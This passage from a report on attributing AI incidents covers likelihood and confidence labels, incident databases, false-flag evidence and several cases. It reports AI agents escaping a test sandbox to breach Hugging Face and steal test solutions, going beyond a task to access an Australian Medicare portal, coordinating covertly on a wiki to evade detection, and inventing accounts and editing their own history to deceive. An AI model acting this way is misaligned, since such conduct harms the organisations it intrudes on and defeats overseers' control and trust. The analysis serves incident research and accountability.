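A writer can also check that the probabilities are consistent. OpenAI was unlikely to be running another company's model in an operation like this, so the claim that OpenAI ran the model should not be rated more probable than the claim that OpenAI developed it. If it is, one of the two estimates needs correcting.

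A journalist with room for two sentences could write: "OpenAI very likely (80–95%) developed the model behind the edits, and it likely (55–80%) ran the agents itself. Confidence in the second judgement is low, because no outsider has seen the company's records."

OpenAI's reference to "our agents" on 5 September would have changed the developer and deployer rows to "almost certain (95–99%)", with high confidence. An updated statement should give the date and say that the admission caused the change. The model's name would still be unknown. The intent row would change less, because OpenAI had an interest in denying intent when it described the incident as misalignment.

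### Anthropic's label for GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic attributed a hacking campaign to a group it called GTG-1002. The attackers had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. Anthropic published a short post and a full report on the campaign, both titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

In the post, Anthropic referred to the attacker as one "whom we assess with high confidence was a Chinese state-sponsored group". Like the Iran estimate, this gives a confidence level but no likelihood. In the full report, Anthropic also left out the confidence level and stated the attribution as fact.

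Readers then supplied their own interpretations. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the Chinese government "highly likely" funded the group, which replaces confidence with likelihood and sponsorship with funding. Translation may explain part of the change, since heise is a German outlet.

Anthropic's "high confidence" label applied only to the deployer claim, which combined the judgements that the group was Chinese and that a state sponsored it. Anthropic could establish the model and developer claims directly because, as Claude's developer and host, it had records of the sessions.

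The full report describes the attackers' methods at length but gives no reasons for naming China. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not reveal.

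The hours and the holiday support the claim that the operators were in China, though an attacker can fake both. Neither is much evidence of who paid the operators. The overlap with earlier groups could be much better evidence of state sponsorship, but that depends on whether anyone else could have used the same infrastructure, and Anthropic had not published the details. Matching targets are weaker evidence, since many kinds of attacker are interested in technology companies, banks and government agencies.

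Security researchers wanted indicators of compromise, the traces that let other people recognise the same attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that an organisation that finds the same tools, or visits from the same computers, can infer that it was a victim of the same campaign. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that the report contained no indicators.

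The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected similar complaints. A consultant known as Kostas T wrote that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator or "attribution hint". A security specialist called djnn listed what such reports usually contain, including domain names, file hashes and the addresses behind phishing emails, and said that little in Anthropic's report was verifiable.

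Klein replied, through CyberScoop, that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. That may have been enough for the defenders who received them, but it did not help anyone else check the attribution. CyberScoop's article does not include an assessment from any recipient.

Publishing the indicators would have let outsiders compare them with earlier campaigns and test the overlap that Klein described. It would not have settled whether China was involved, because a list of addresses shows that only if somebody has already linked the addresses to a Chinese group.

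Other critics questioned how much of the work Claude did, as Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports. Their doubts about the 90% figure are separate from the question of who ran the campaign.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own private system than to use a closely monitored American one. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. Someone who wanted China to be blamed could also have chosen a monitored system, so Anthropic should have explained which alternatives it had considered when it gave its confidence label.

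The Stack contrasted the report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity assessed "with a high degree of confidence" that a group called UTA0388 used language models. It acknowledged that no single item could prove this, but listed the evidence that together persuaded it, including nonsensical decisions and the campaign's pace and variety. It also published indicators. Like the other report's assessment, Volexity's did not state a likelihood separately from its confidence, but readers could see the reasons for that confidence.

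A clearer version of Anthropic's label might read: "The operators were very likely (80–95%) in China and likely (55–80%) sponsored by a state. We have high confidence in the first judgement and moderate confidence in the second, which depends on evidence about infrastructure that we cannot publish." The percentages and confidence levels are invented for this example, since Anthropic gave no likelihood and only one confidence level.

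Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) called the November case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". That sounds weaker than "high confidence", but Anthropic may not have changed its assessment, because it uses "suspected state-sponsored groups" as a general description elsewhere in the report. Anthropic could have removed the doubt by stating whether its judgement had changed.

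The 2026 report includes indicators for several other groups, and some of its attributions are more precise. Anthropic traced one network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It said it could not confirm which customers had commissioned the content and had found no evidence that any government directed it.

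## How AI incident databases record a partial attribution

People often consult incident databases to learn how frequently a company's agents cause harm. These databases reduce each case to a few fields, so an attribution that gave a likelihood and a confidence level for every claim may be stored as only a company's name.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of events in which AI systems allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Its detailed rules for these fields are in Version 2 of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), published on 1 October 2026. Atherton and McGregor write that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not judge whether every claim is true. Editors save each source document as a "report", then write or update the incident record it supports. A second news article about DseWiki is therefore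 another report on the same incident.

### Where each claim goes

| Claim | Place in the record | If nobody knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| System | The decision to include the event, and a class such as "AI agent systems" | Editors leave the event out |
| Model | Implicated systems | A class such as "Large language models" |
| Developer | Alleged developer | A class such as "Generative AI developers", or no entry |
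| Deployer | Alleged deployer | A class such as "Scammers", or no entry |
| Intent | No field | Editors usually omit it |

The system claim matters most because the other fields depend on it. Editors can include an event without knowing the exact model, but at least one source must show that AI was involved. They do not record strange edits as an incident if a simple script could have made them, however much damage the edits did. If later reporting undermines the evidence of AI involvement, editors may reclassify or remove the record.

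Editors apply the class "AI agent systems" only if the evidence shows that a system carried out several consequential steps through tools, permissions or other software. A company's use of the word "agent" in its marketing is not enough.

The AI Incident Database defines a developer broadly, as whoever built, trained, supplied or materially produced the AI technology, which can include the author of a harness. In Incident 1642, an agent powered by Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly removed another member from a gym's waiting list. Editors listed Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw harness, as a developer, according to the database's *AI agent system developers* page. Anyone counting incidents by developer should therefore check whether each name belongs to the model's maker or the harness's author.

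Editors list products and models under "implicated systems," separately from the companies that made them, so they can record a developer without a model. They would do this if a company admitted that its agents were responsible but did not name the model.

### Names, classes and blanks

Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create "Unknown" entries. If a source supports a general role, editors use a class, such as "chatbot developers" or "scammers". If even the role is uncertain, they leave out the specific name.

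Older records don't all follow this rule. In August 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Unknown AI developers* page still listed incidents under that label. One, about scammers who impersonated small businesses, listed both "Unknown AI developers" and OpenAI as developers, so a researcher could count its developer as both identified and unidentified. In another, the listed developer was a man accused of using AI to make illegal images and the listed deployer was "Unknown AI developers", which reverses the guide's definitions.

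Classes can also be misread because editors add them beside known names to make similar incidents easier to find. "AI agent system developers" may describe OpenAI in one record and stand in for an unidentified company in another. To count unidentified developers, a researcher has to look for records with a class but no name.

Editors must not infer a developer from a system's visual style or from how common the developer's products are. For influence campaigns, Atherton and McGregor extend this rule to writing style. The ban on using market share is particularly important for statistics. If editors named the most popular company whenever they were unsure, the database would show that company causing the most incidents, and later editors would seem to have more reason to name it.

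The rule restricts an editor's own guesses. If researchers published a fingerprinting test that identified a model, an editor could probably record the developer and credit the researchers with the finding, since under the guide a "credible attribution" counts as evidence of AI involvement. But Atherton and McGregor warn that a detection tool's output may not be enough to state as fact that material is AI-generated. The same caution seems right for a tool that identifies a model.

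Naming a deployer requires similar care. Atherton and McGregor write that an account's origin, language or themes do not by themselves show that a state controls an influence operation. In Operation Snowball, the operator wrote to the agent in Chinese. Under this rule, an editor could record the deployer as an unidentified attacker but could not name the Chinese government on that basis alone.

The guide includes a short note for cases with no identified model, in which the editor states who attributed the event to AI and adds that "the specific model or developer has not been publicly identified". In the invented Tarnwick case, a wiki's owner blamed Tarnwick because an account was called "TarnwickResearcher". A cautious editor would put a class in the developer field, mention the account name in the description and add this note. Once the car-parts dealer admitted running the agent, the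 editor could name the dealer as deployer.

### What "allegedly" and "reportedly" mean

Atherton and McGregor match the wording of an incident's title to the kind of source behind it.

| Source | Preferred wording |
|---|---|
| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| A company's admission | The admitted event as fact, with caution about any disputed cause or harm |
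| A formal finding by a court or regulator | The finding as fact, naming the court or regulator if useful |
| A settlement without an admission | The underlying wrongdoing remains "alleged" |
| A dispute over whether material is authentic or AI-generated | The conclusion, attributed to whoever reached it |

None of these words stands for a probability. Suppose one wiki owner accuses Tarnwick because of a username, while another sues Tarnwick and attaches the model host's logs. The first accusation might have a 30% chance of being correct and the second a 97% chance. Both are allegations, so an editor could use "allegedly" for both. If the second case settled without an admission, neither the wording nor the evidence would change.

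The word "alleged" in the field names is even less informative, because it applies to every name entered there. OpenAI's name in the developer field for DseWiki would have looked the same the day before the company's admission, when the evidence was circumstantial, as it would have the day after, when the evidence included the company's own statement.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* describes the DseWiki agents as "OpenAI-Linked" in the title and "apparently linked to OpenAI" in the description, but it lists OpenAI in both the developer and deployer fields, just as the Hugging Face record does. It lists only the wiki and "AI agent systems" as implicated systems, which is appropriate because OpenAI had not named a model.

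The description includes OpenAI's objection to the word "hacking" but not its later statement that the agents were its own. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to choose titles that will stay accurate as a case develops, and to change a description only if new information alters the essential event, harm or AI mechanism. This keeps records stable, but a record can still make an attribution look tentative after the developer has admitted it.

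An editor could fix this with a dated note. For DseWiki, it might read, "4 September 2026: outside researchers attributed the agents to OpenAI. 5 September 2026: OpenAI called them 'our agents'." The note could also include a likelihood if the researchers had published one. Atherton and McGregor already allow notes about later developments and about uncertainty that another editor could not easily reconstruct.

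### The Hugging Face record on two dates

Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. The first two columns of entries below apply the Version 2 rules to what was public on each date. The last column shows the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* as it stood on 24 November.

| Field | Evidence on 16 July | Evidence on 21 July | Live entry |
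|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Agent System Reportedly Compromised Part of Hugging Face's Production Infrastructure | OpenAI Models Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation | Same as 21 July, but with "Reportedly" |
| Incident date | 11 July, inferred | 11 July, inferred | 11 July, inferred |
| Alleged developer | Large language model developers; AI agent system developers | OpenAI, with the same classes | OpenAI, with the same classes |
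| Alleged deployer | AI agent system deployers | OpenAI, with the same class | OpenAI, with the same class |
| Alleged harmed parties | Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI | Hugging Face; OpenAI |
| Implicated AI models and classes | Large language models; AI agent systems | GPT-5.6 Sol; an unidentified pre-release OpenAI model; the same classes | As on 21 July, plus "OpenAI large language models" |
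| Other implicated systems | Hugging Face's production infrastructure | The same, plus OpenAI's research infrastructure and ExploitGym | As on 21 July |
| Description | Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent system used a malicious dataset to enter its infrastructure and accessed internal datasets and credentials | OpenAI reported that its models escaped a test environment and took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database | OpenAI reported that its models went beyond their sandbox; they "allegedly" reached Hugging Face and accessed test solutions |
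| Editor's note | Hugging Face attributed the activity to AI; nobody had publicly identified the model or developer | OpenAI attributed the activity to its own models on 21 July | Six dated notes, including both announcements |

In the evidence available on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which LLM the agents used. This supports recording the class "Large language models", but not a particular model or company. Hugging Face's guesses about the kind of model do not belong in the database fields.

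The deployer field is the easiest to get wrong. Hugging Face had called the intruder an "attacker" and informed law enforcement, so an editor might have chosen "Cybercriminals" or "Agentic threat actors", both of which the database uses elsewhere. Either would have implied malice, although the database has no field for intent. "AI agent system deployers" means only that somebody ran the agents, so it was still correct after OpenAI came forward.

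The incident date is also inferred. Hugging Face said that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend. The last weekend before the announcement started on Saturday, 11 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later gave the same date for the start of the intrusion.

**The evidence on 21 July.** OpenAI (2026) wrote that a combination of its models had driven the incident during an internal test. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and described the other only as "an even more capable pre-release model". From this, a database editor can name OpenAI as developer and deployer and list one model by name. Axios' headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), mentions only one model, so an editor who relied on it would probably have left out the unnamed model.

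OpenAI also belongs among the harmed parties, because its models had compromised its own research systems too. It therefore appears in three roles in the same record, so anyone searching for incidents involving OpenAI should specify which role they mean.

The live entry and the 21 July column contain nearly the same names, but the live wording is more cautious than the rules require. OpenAI had admitted the intrusion and the theft of test solutions, so neither "Reportedly" in the title nor "allegedly" in the description was needed. Atherton edited the record himself. The rules are defaults, and the title may predate them, but readers could wrongly conclude that someone still disputes OpenAI's role.

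The label "Unidentified pre-release OpenAI model" is also out of date. It was accurate on 21 July, but on 28 July OpenAI said it had never intended to release the model. "Pre-release" now suggests that customers might expect to receive it.

The AI Incident Database had no record of the incident during the five days when the developer was unknown. According to a note in an older copy of the record, *インシデント 1604* (2026), the editor created it on 22 July. OpenAI had come forward by then. The live record's notes include Hugging Face's announcement but omit that Hugging Face could not identify the model. A researcher studying how long attribution takes would have to go back to the original announcement.

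The creation date had disappeared from the notes by 24 November. The copy from early September had eight reports attached, and the November version had 12. Researchers who cite a record should therefore save a dated copy.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor draws on news articles and lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards, while the AI Incident Database's numbering has passed 1,800. AI writes the monitor's short summary of each event. The OECD labels these summaries as AI-generated and states that the information does not represent its official views.

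Three OECD entries cover the DseWiki activity, which the AI Incident Database dates from 24 May 2026. The summary in *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (5 September 2026) dates the start of the activity to "May 2023", and the summary in *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (6 September 2026) dates the activity to "spring 2024". Reuters' headline referred to "this spring" without a year, so the software may have supplied the wrong one. A researcher who used these summaries could count the same event twice, dating it three years too early in one case and two in the other.

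The third entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, gives no year for the activity. Its summary combines the wiki edits with the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI had said the two were unrelated.

The wording of the attribution also varies. The agents are described as "linked to OpenAI" in the first summary and as OpenAI agents in the other two. A reader can't tell whether this difference reflects OpenAI's admission on 5 September or just how the software worded the summaries. The three entries have categories for the affected industry, the type of harm and the AI system's task, but no separate fields for the developer or deployer.

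The monitor's entries on the Hugging Face intrusion contain similar problems. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, correctly names OpenAI and GPT-5.6 Sol. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated a week later, identifies the system as ChatGPT when explaining why the event qualified. The agents were running in an internal evaluation, not in ChatGPT. The summary also states that the models breached "four other platforms", whereas OpenAI had reported access to four accounts on four services.

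The summary in OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) lists Modal among the breached companies. According to a Reuters report attached to the AI Incident Database's record, the agent compromised one of Modal's customers, and a Modal executive stressed that Modal itself had not been hacked. The OECD summary also states that no agents left OpenAI's network. That claim is hard to reconcile with a break-in at another company, unless it means that nobody copied the models themselves to an outside machine.

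The most serious attribution error is in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). Its summary describes models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic attacking outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face", but only OpenAI's models carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. The AI Incident Database records the incidents involving Meta's and Anthropic's models separately, with different targets. Anyone who copied the OECD sentence would accuse Meta and Anthropic of an intrusion in which they had no known part.

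The monitor is still useful despite these errors. It covers far more events than a small group of editors could, and its entries list the underlying news articles. An investigator can use it to find those articles, then take the dates and attributions from them.

### Trackers of agent incidents

Several newer collections focus on AI agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Readers can filter the cases by source and model. METR scores how far each agent went beyond its task and how much it concealed, but does not label confidence in the attribution.

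METR has less need for a way to record partial attributions, because most of its cases come from people who knew which model they were using. Eighteen come from its own evaluations, 21 from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. METR presumably knows more about those two than it can publish, so the developer's name was withheld rather than unknown.

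Identity is harder to check in a collection based on social media posts. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations and commands shared on X. They looked for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or deployers did not intend. They identified 698 related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

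The researchers included only incidents that scored at least five out of nine on their scale for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. A high score therefore doesn't mean they were confident about which model was involved or who deployed it. They also removed usernames and other account details to protect the people who posted, which was reasonable for a study of behaviour but removed one of the few clues to who had run the system.

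The search terms included the names of AI models and companies. A post that named a well-known model could match more of these terms than a post about an unidentified agent, so the collection may contain relatively few cases where the model is unknown.

One small project does have a label for failed attribution. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a site run by a single practitioner, had three case files in June 2026. Two were labeled "No investigation published". The third, on the "MJ Rathbun" agent that published an attack on a software maintainer, was labeled "Attribution blocked" because nobody had reliably identified the deployer.

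That label is more informative than a blank because it records that someone looked for an answer. It would be clearer if it specified which claim was blocked, since the obstacles to naming a deployer may not apply to naming the model. The site also calls attribution in this case "structurally impossible", which is too strong because the model's host or the agent's operator could still produce records that identify the deployer.

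| Collection | Main source of cases | How it records identity | Label for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports, summarised by editors | Separate fields for developer, deployer and systems | "Alleged" and "reportedly", with no probability |
| OECD | News articles, summarised by AI | In the summary text | None in the DseWiki entries |
| METR | Evaluations and company disclosures | By model | None |
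| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Transcripts shared on X | Usernames removed | None for identity in the score; it rates evidence of scheming |
| AI Investigations | Public records | In each case file | "Attribution blocked" in one of three cases |

None of these collections gives separate likelihoods for the developer and deployer, and they rarely hold the evidence needed to work them out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* identifies activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools as useful for explaining an incident, and recommends that developers and deployers keep them for investigators. AI Investigations notes that open incident databases contain none of the evidence on its checklist. Readers can find a possible attribution in a database, but they have to go back to the sources to test it.

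### What blanks do to the counts

Missing developer names can distort comparisons between companies because some developers leave far more evidence than others, which makes their incidents easier to identify.

In an invented example, Tarnwick rents out a hosted model and publishes the addresses its agents use. Another company, Brackwell, releases an open-weight model. Each company's model is involved in 40 incidents in a year. Outside observers identify the developer in 80% of Tarnwick's incidents but only 20% of Brackwell's.

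| | Tarnwick | Brackwell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Developer identified | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Developer left blank | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Share of identified incidents | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The database lists 32 incidents for Tarnwick and eight for Brackwell. Tarnwick appears to cause four times as many only because it is easier to identify as the developer.

Dividing the blanks in the same proportion doesn't help, because the ratio would still be four to one and the totals would only look complete. Tarnwick would receive 32 of the 40 blanks and Brackwell eight, giving totals of 64 and 16.

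Someone who knew the identification rates could correct the figures: 32 ÷ 0.8 = 40 and 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40. But the database contains only the identified cases and the blanks, so its users can't calculate these rates from it. Even if they knew that each blank belonged to one of the two companies, Tarnwick's true total could be from 32 to 72 and Brackwell's from 8 to 48, so they couldn't tell which company had more incidents.

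Trends can mislead in the same way. Suppose Brackwell helps investigators recognise its model, and the share of its incidents they can identify rises from 20% to 60%. If it had 40 incidents in each year, its recorded count would rise from eight to 24, and it would seem three times as dangerous because it had become more open.

On an older, undated page of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses the AI Incident Database's records, the developer is unknown in almost half of the reported incidents. Among incidents since 2015 in which the developer was one of the ten most frequently reported, the page attributes 14% to OpenAI and 10% to Meta, the two highest shares.

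Those percentages are hard to interpret. If they exclude incidents with unknown developers and each incident has one developer, the other eight companies must share the remaining 76%, an average of 9.5% each. All eight would then have almost as many incidents as Meta, which is possible but unlikely. The figures make more sense if the tracker counted "unknown" as one of the ten developers.

If the percentages exclude the unknown cases, OpenAI was the developer in at most about 7% of all incidents. If they include "unknown" as one of the ten, at about 48% of the total, OpenAI accounts for 14 ÷ 52, or about 27%, of the incidents with a named top developer. A journalist could report either figure as OpenAI's share without realising that the two have different denominators.

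MIT also notes a dramatic increase in incidents associated with OpenAI in 2023, after the public launch of ChatGPT. Wider use of OpenAI's products probably explains much of this. But victims and reporters also came to recognise the name ChatGPT, which would have made its developer easier to record. The counts alone don't show how much each effect contributed.

The new rule against "Unknown" entries could change the statistics again. If editors replace "Unknown AI developers" with "Generative AI developers", software that counts the word "unknown" will find fewer cases, even though nobody has identified another company. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging or renaming entities can change totals without any new incident, and advise researchers to record the date they used the data.

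Incident totals also depend on how editors divide events into incidents. The AI Incident Database has separate records for OpenAI-linked agents on DseWiki, at Vanderbilt University and on RubyGems. It also divides Anthropic's evaluations with a company called Irregular into three incidents. Separate records help readers find each victim, but they don't necessarily represent independent failures.

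Differences in how much companies disclose can distort the counts even when every developer is known. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic. This is good evidence that Anthropic published many detailed examples, but very weak evidence that its agents misbehave more often than other companies'. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

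Atherton and McGregor therefore advise against using incident counts as comparative safety rates without both a sound measure of how much people use each system and a clear account of what the database misses. A table of developers should at least show how many incidents have a named developer, how many have only a class and how many have neither. It should also separate companies' admissions from attributions by outsiders. In the Tarnwick example, the table would show 40 unidentified incidents beside the 32 and the eight, so readers could see why they shouldn't rank the two companies.

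## Wrong and missing attributions, and the decision to publish

Errors in an incident database often begin with an attribution that somebody published too firmly or never published. Over-attribution, or naming a party more firmly than the evidence allows, mainly hurts the party named. Under-attribution, or failing to name a party that the evidence does support, mainly hurts victims, who can't protect themselves from activity they don't know about.

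### Planted clues and Olympic Destroyer

The Olympic Destroyer malware struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. According to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*, it also hit a French IT supplier, a software company serving ski resorts, and two resort hotels. Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* reports that suspicion fell on Russia, whose athletes faced a doping ban, and on China and North Korea.

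Comparing the code with older malware did not identify the attacker. Cisco Talos, a security research team, explained that two groups may take code from the same source, and that attackers sometimes include another group's features to mislead analysts. On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) declined to name anyone and warned that overlaps with several unrelated groups might themselves indicate a false flag.

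Kaspersky then found what looked like much better evidence in Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the part that destroys files. Some Windows programs contain a "Rich header", a block of data about the tools used to build them. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky's finding that the wiper's header was a "100% match" with malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. The header matched no other file known to Kaspersky.

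SecurityWeek reported that researchers who visited a South Korean target found inconsistencies with the Lazarus explanation. Igor Soumenkov, a Kaspersky researcher, re-examined the header and found that it was forged. It did not match the program it was attached to, and Kaspersky concluded on its research site, Securelist, that the attackers had deliberately copied it from Lazarus samples. The wiper also deleted files in much the same way as a Lazarus program, but Kaspersky considered that only a weak link.

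Kaspersky's search for other matching files measured how often the header appears by accident, but could not measure how often somebody copies it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of Lazarus programs contain the header and one in 100,000 other programs contains it by chance. The likelihood ratio is then 90,000. With a 5% chance that another attacker would copy the header, the ratio falls to about 18.

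Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that, as far as his team knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before. He thought the attackers had expected somebody to find it and had counted on the forgery being hard to prove. Even an obscure clue can therefore be planted, and analysts should test it against other details the forger would also have had to get right.

Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the forger. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the attribution "still an open question", although the company had noticed services and methods that the Russian-speaking group Sofacy had used before. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks, including this one.

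AI agents can also leave misleading evidence without a human forging it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler summarises an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In one of AISI's evaluations, an agent invented accounts to fake other people's support for its contribution to a software project. It also edited its earlier public activity to appear harmless. Someone who saved the pages afterwards could have mistaken the agent for several people and missed what it originally wrote.

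### From "built by" to "ordered by"

Writers can also over-attribute when all their evidence is genuine. In the invented Tarnwick case, where a car-parts dealer ran the agent, a headline could describe the edits in three ways:

- "Agent built on Tarnwick's model edits wiki" is true.
- "Tarnwick's agent edits wiki" suggests that Tarnwick ran the agent, which is false.
- "Tarnwick vandalises wiki" suggests that Tarnwick wanted the edits, which is also false.

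Each version is shorter than the one before, so an editor trimming a headline could introduce both errors without noticing. Much of the confusion comes from the possessive, since "Tarnwick's agent" can mean an agent that Tarnwick developed or one that it deployed. Before OpenAI's admission about DseWiki, the evidence made it very likely that OpenAI had developed the model and very unlikely that it had intended the edits. An editor who accused OpenAI of vandalism in a headline would have replaced a well-supported claim with one that was probably false.

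The developer's nationality can make this slide easier. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and predicts that an international crisis would have followed. The evidence about intent would have been the same, but many readers would probably have assumed that a government was involved.

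Schneier also asks why American prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Proof that OpenAI built and ran the agents does not answer that question, because intent still matters. Lowenstein Sandler adds that showing an agent understood it was acting on real systems would not by itself settle any legal test of intent.

### Hugging Face's corrections

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the July intrusion on 27 July 2026, after OpenAI had admitted its role. In it, Hugging Face also named Modal, a cloud computing provider that hosted a system the agents had used as a base; ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking; and CyberGym, a related project.

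Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the system involved was a customer's application, which the customer had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's platform remained secure, and the agents did not affect other customers. Early readers could easily have concluded instead that the agents had broken into Modal.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had "quietly updated" its timeline to clear Modal. But the article's account of Modal begins by reporting that OpenAI's agent had "accessed" Modal's systems, the claim Hugging Face had just corrected. A reader who stopped there would have missed the correction.

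The CyberGym error took another day to correct. On 29 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the agent had reached infrastructure tied to CyberGym. Arkolith's *Modal Says OpenAI Agent Used Customer Sandbox*, a minor source, reported that the timeline described an existing CyberGym harness. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face corrected this on 30 July. The harness, which an unknown third party had set up and labelled CyberGym, included an access point that the project's own version lacks.

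The label on that harness was no better evidence than a username, and a project's maintainers may never learn that someone has used its name.

The changes are visible because other people copied the text at different times. skybrian posted an early version to the discussion site Tildes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, and Schneier quoted the corrected version on 3 August.

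| Subject | Earlier account | Corrected account | Actual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | A sandbox "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure" | A harness "hosted by a user of a third-party infrastructure provider" | Hosted the customer's application |
| ExploitGym | The test the agent was running, with no statement about its maintainers | OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure; the maintainers "had no involvement" | Supplied the test |
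| CyberGym | An "existing CyberGym execution harness", as Arkolith reported it | An unknown third party ran the harness and chose the label, as Dubach reports | No known part in running it |
| Five datasets | "ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions" | Names and files that "suggest a connection" to the challenges | Customer content that the agents accessed |

Modal, ExploitGym and CyberGym were linked through hosting or software, and that link had started to look like responsibility for running something. Hugging Face's attribution to OpenAI was correct throughout, but an investigator can be right about the main suspect and still damage the reputation of a company mentioned in one sentence.

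Repetition made these errors look better supported than they were. The posts on Tildes and Arkolith both relied on Hugging Face's timeline, so they added no evidence about CyberGym. An analyst who reads twenty articles should write down where each one got the claim and count the original sources. Here the only original sources were Hugging Face's logs, Modal's knowledge of its own platform, and Axios' unnamed source. Modal's account deserved the most weight on whether anyone had broken into Modal, although Modal had a reason to defend itself.

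### Why a supported attribution goes missing

Missing logs are the simplest cause of under-attribution. Sometimes a victim doesn't know there is anything to attribute, as with the three organisations whose systems Claude models breached. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic found those cases by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's July disclosure. Outsiders could not have investigated the breaches until Anthropic disclosed them.

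A company's silence has a similar effect when the victim does have logs. A site owner may have thousands of requests from rented cloud addresses and no way to find the customer behind them. If the host doesn't answer, the owner can't tell whether the host searched and found nothing or never looked.

Fear of legal action can stop an observer with good evidence from publishing. A volunteer who names a large company risks a lawsuit they can't afford, even if they would win. Staying silent doesn't harm the volunteer, although it may leave a dozen other site owners exposed. The observer therefore has a personal reason to demand more certainty than the public interest requires.

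Some editors avoid the risk of a wrong attribution by waiting for the developer to admit involvement. This rule would have prevented wrong guesses during the five days when Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. But it also lets the suspected developer decide whether it is named. Only companies that admit their incidents would appear in the record, which would further skew the counts by developer. An admission is excellent evidence, but a host's logs or a successful canary test can be good enough without one.

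### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026 (UTC). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, puts the access at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time.

The portal held statistics, not individual medical claims. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), a weak source, reports that, according to OpenAI, the agent's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent struggled to find the published figures and went beyond its task.

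By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The government announced the breach on 24 September. This table uses Australian dates:

| Delay | Length | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
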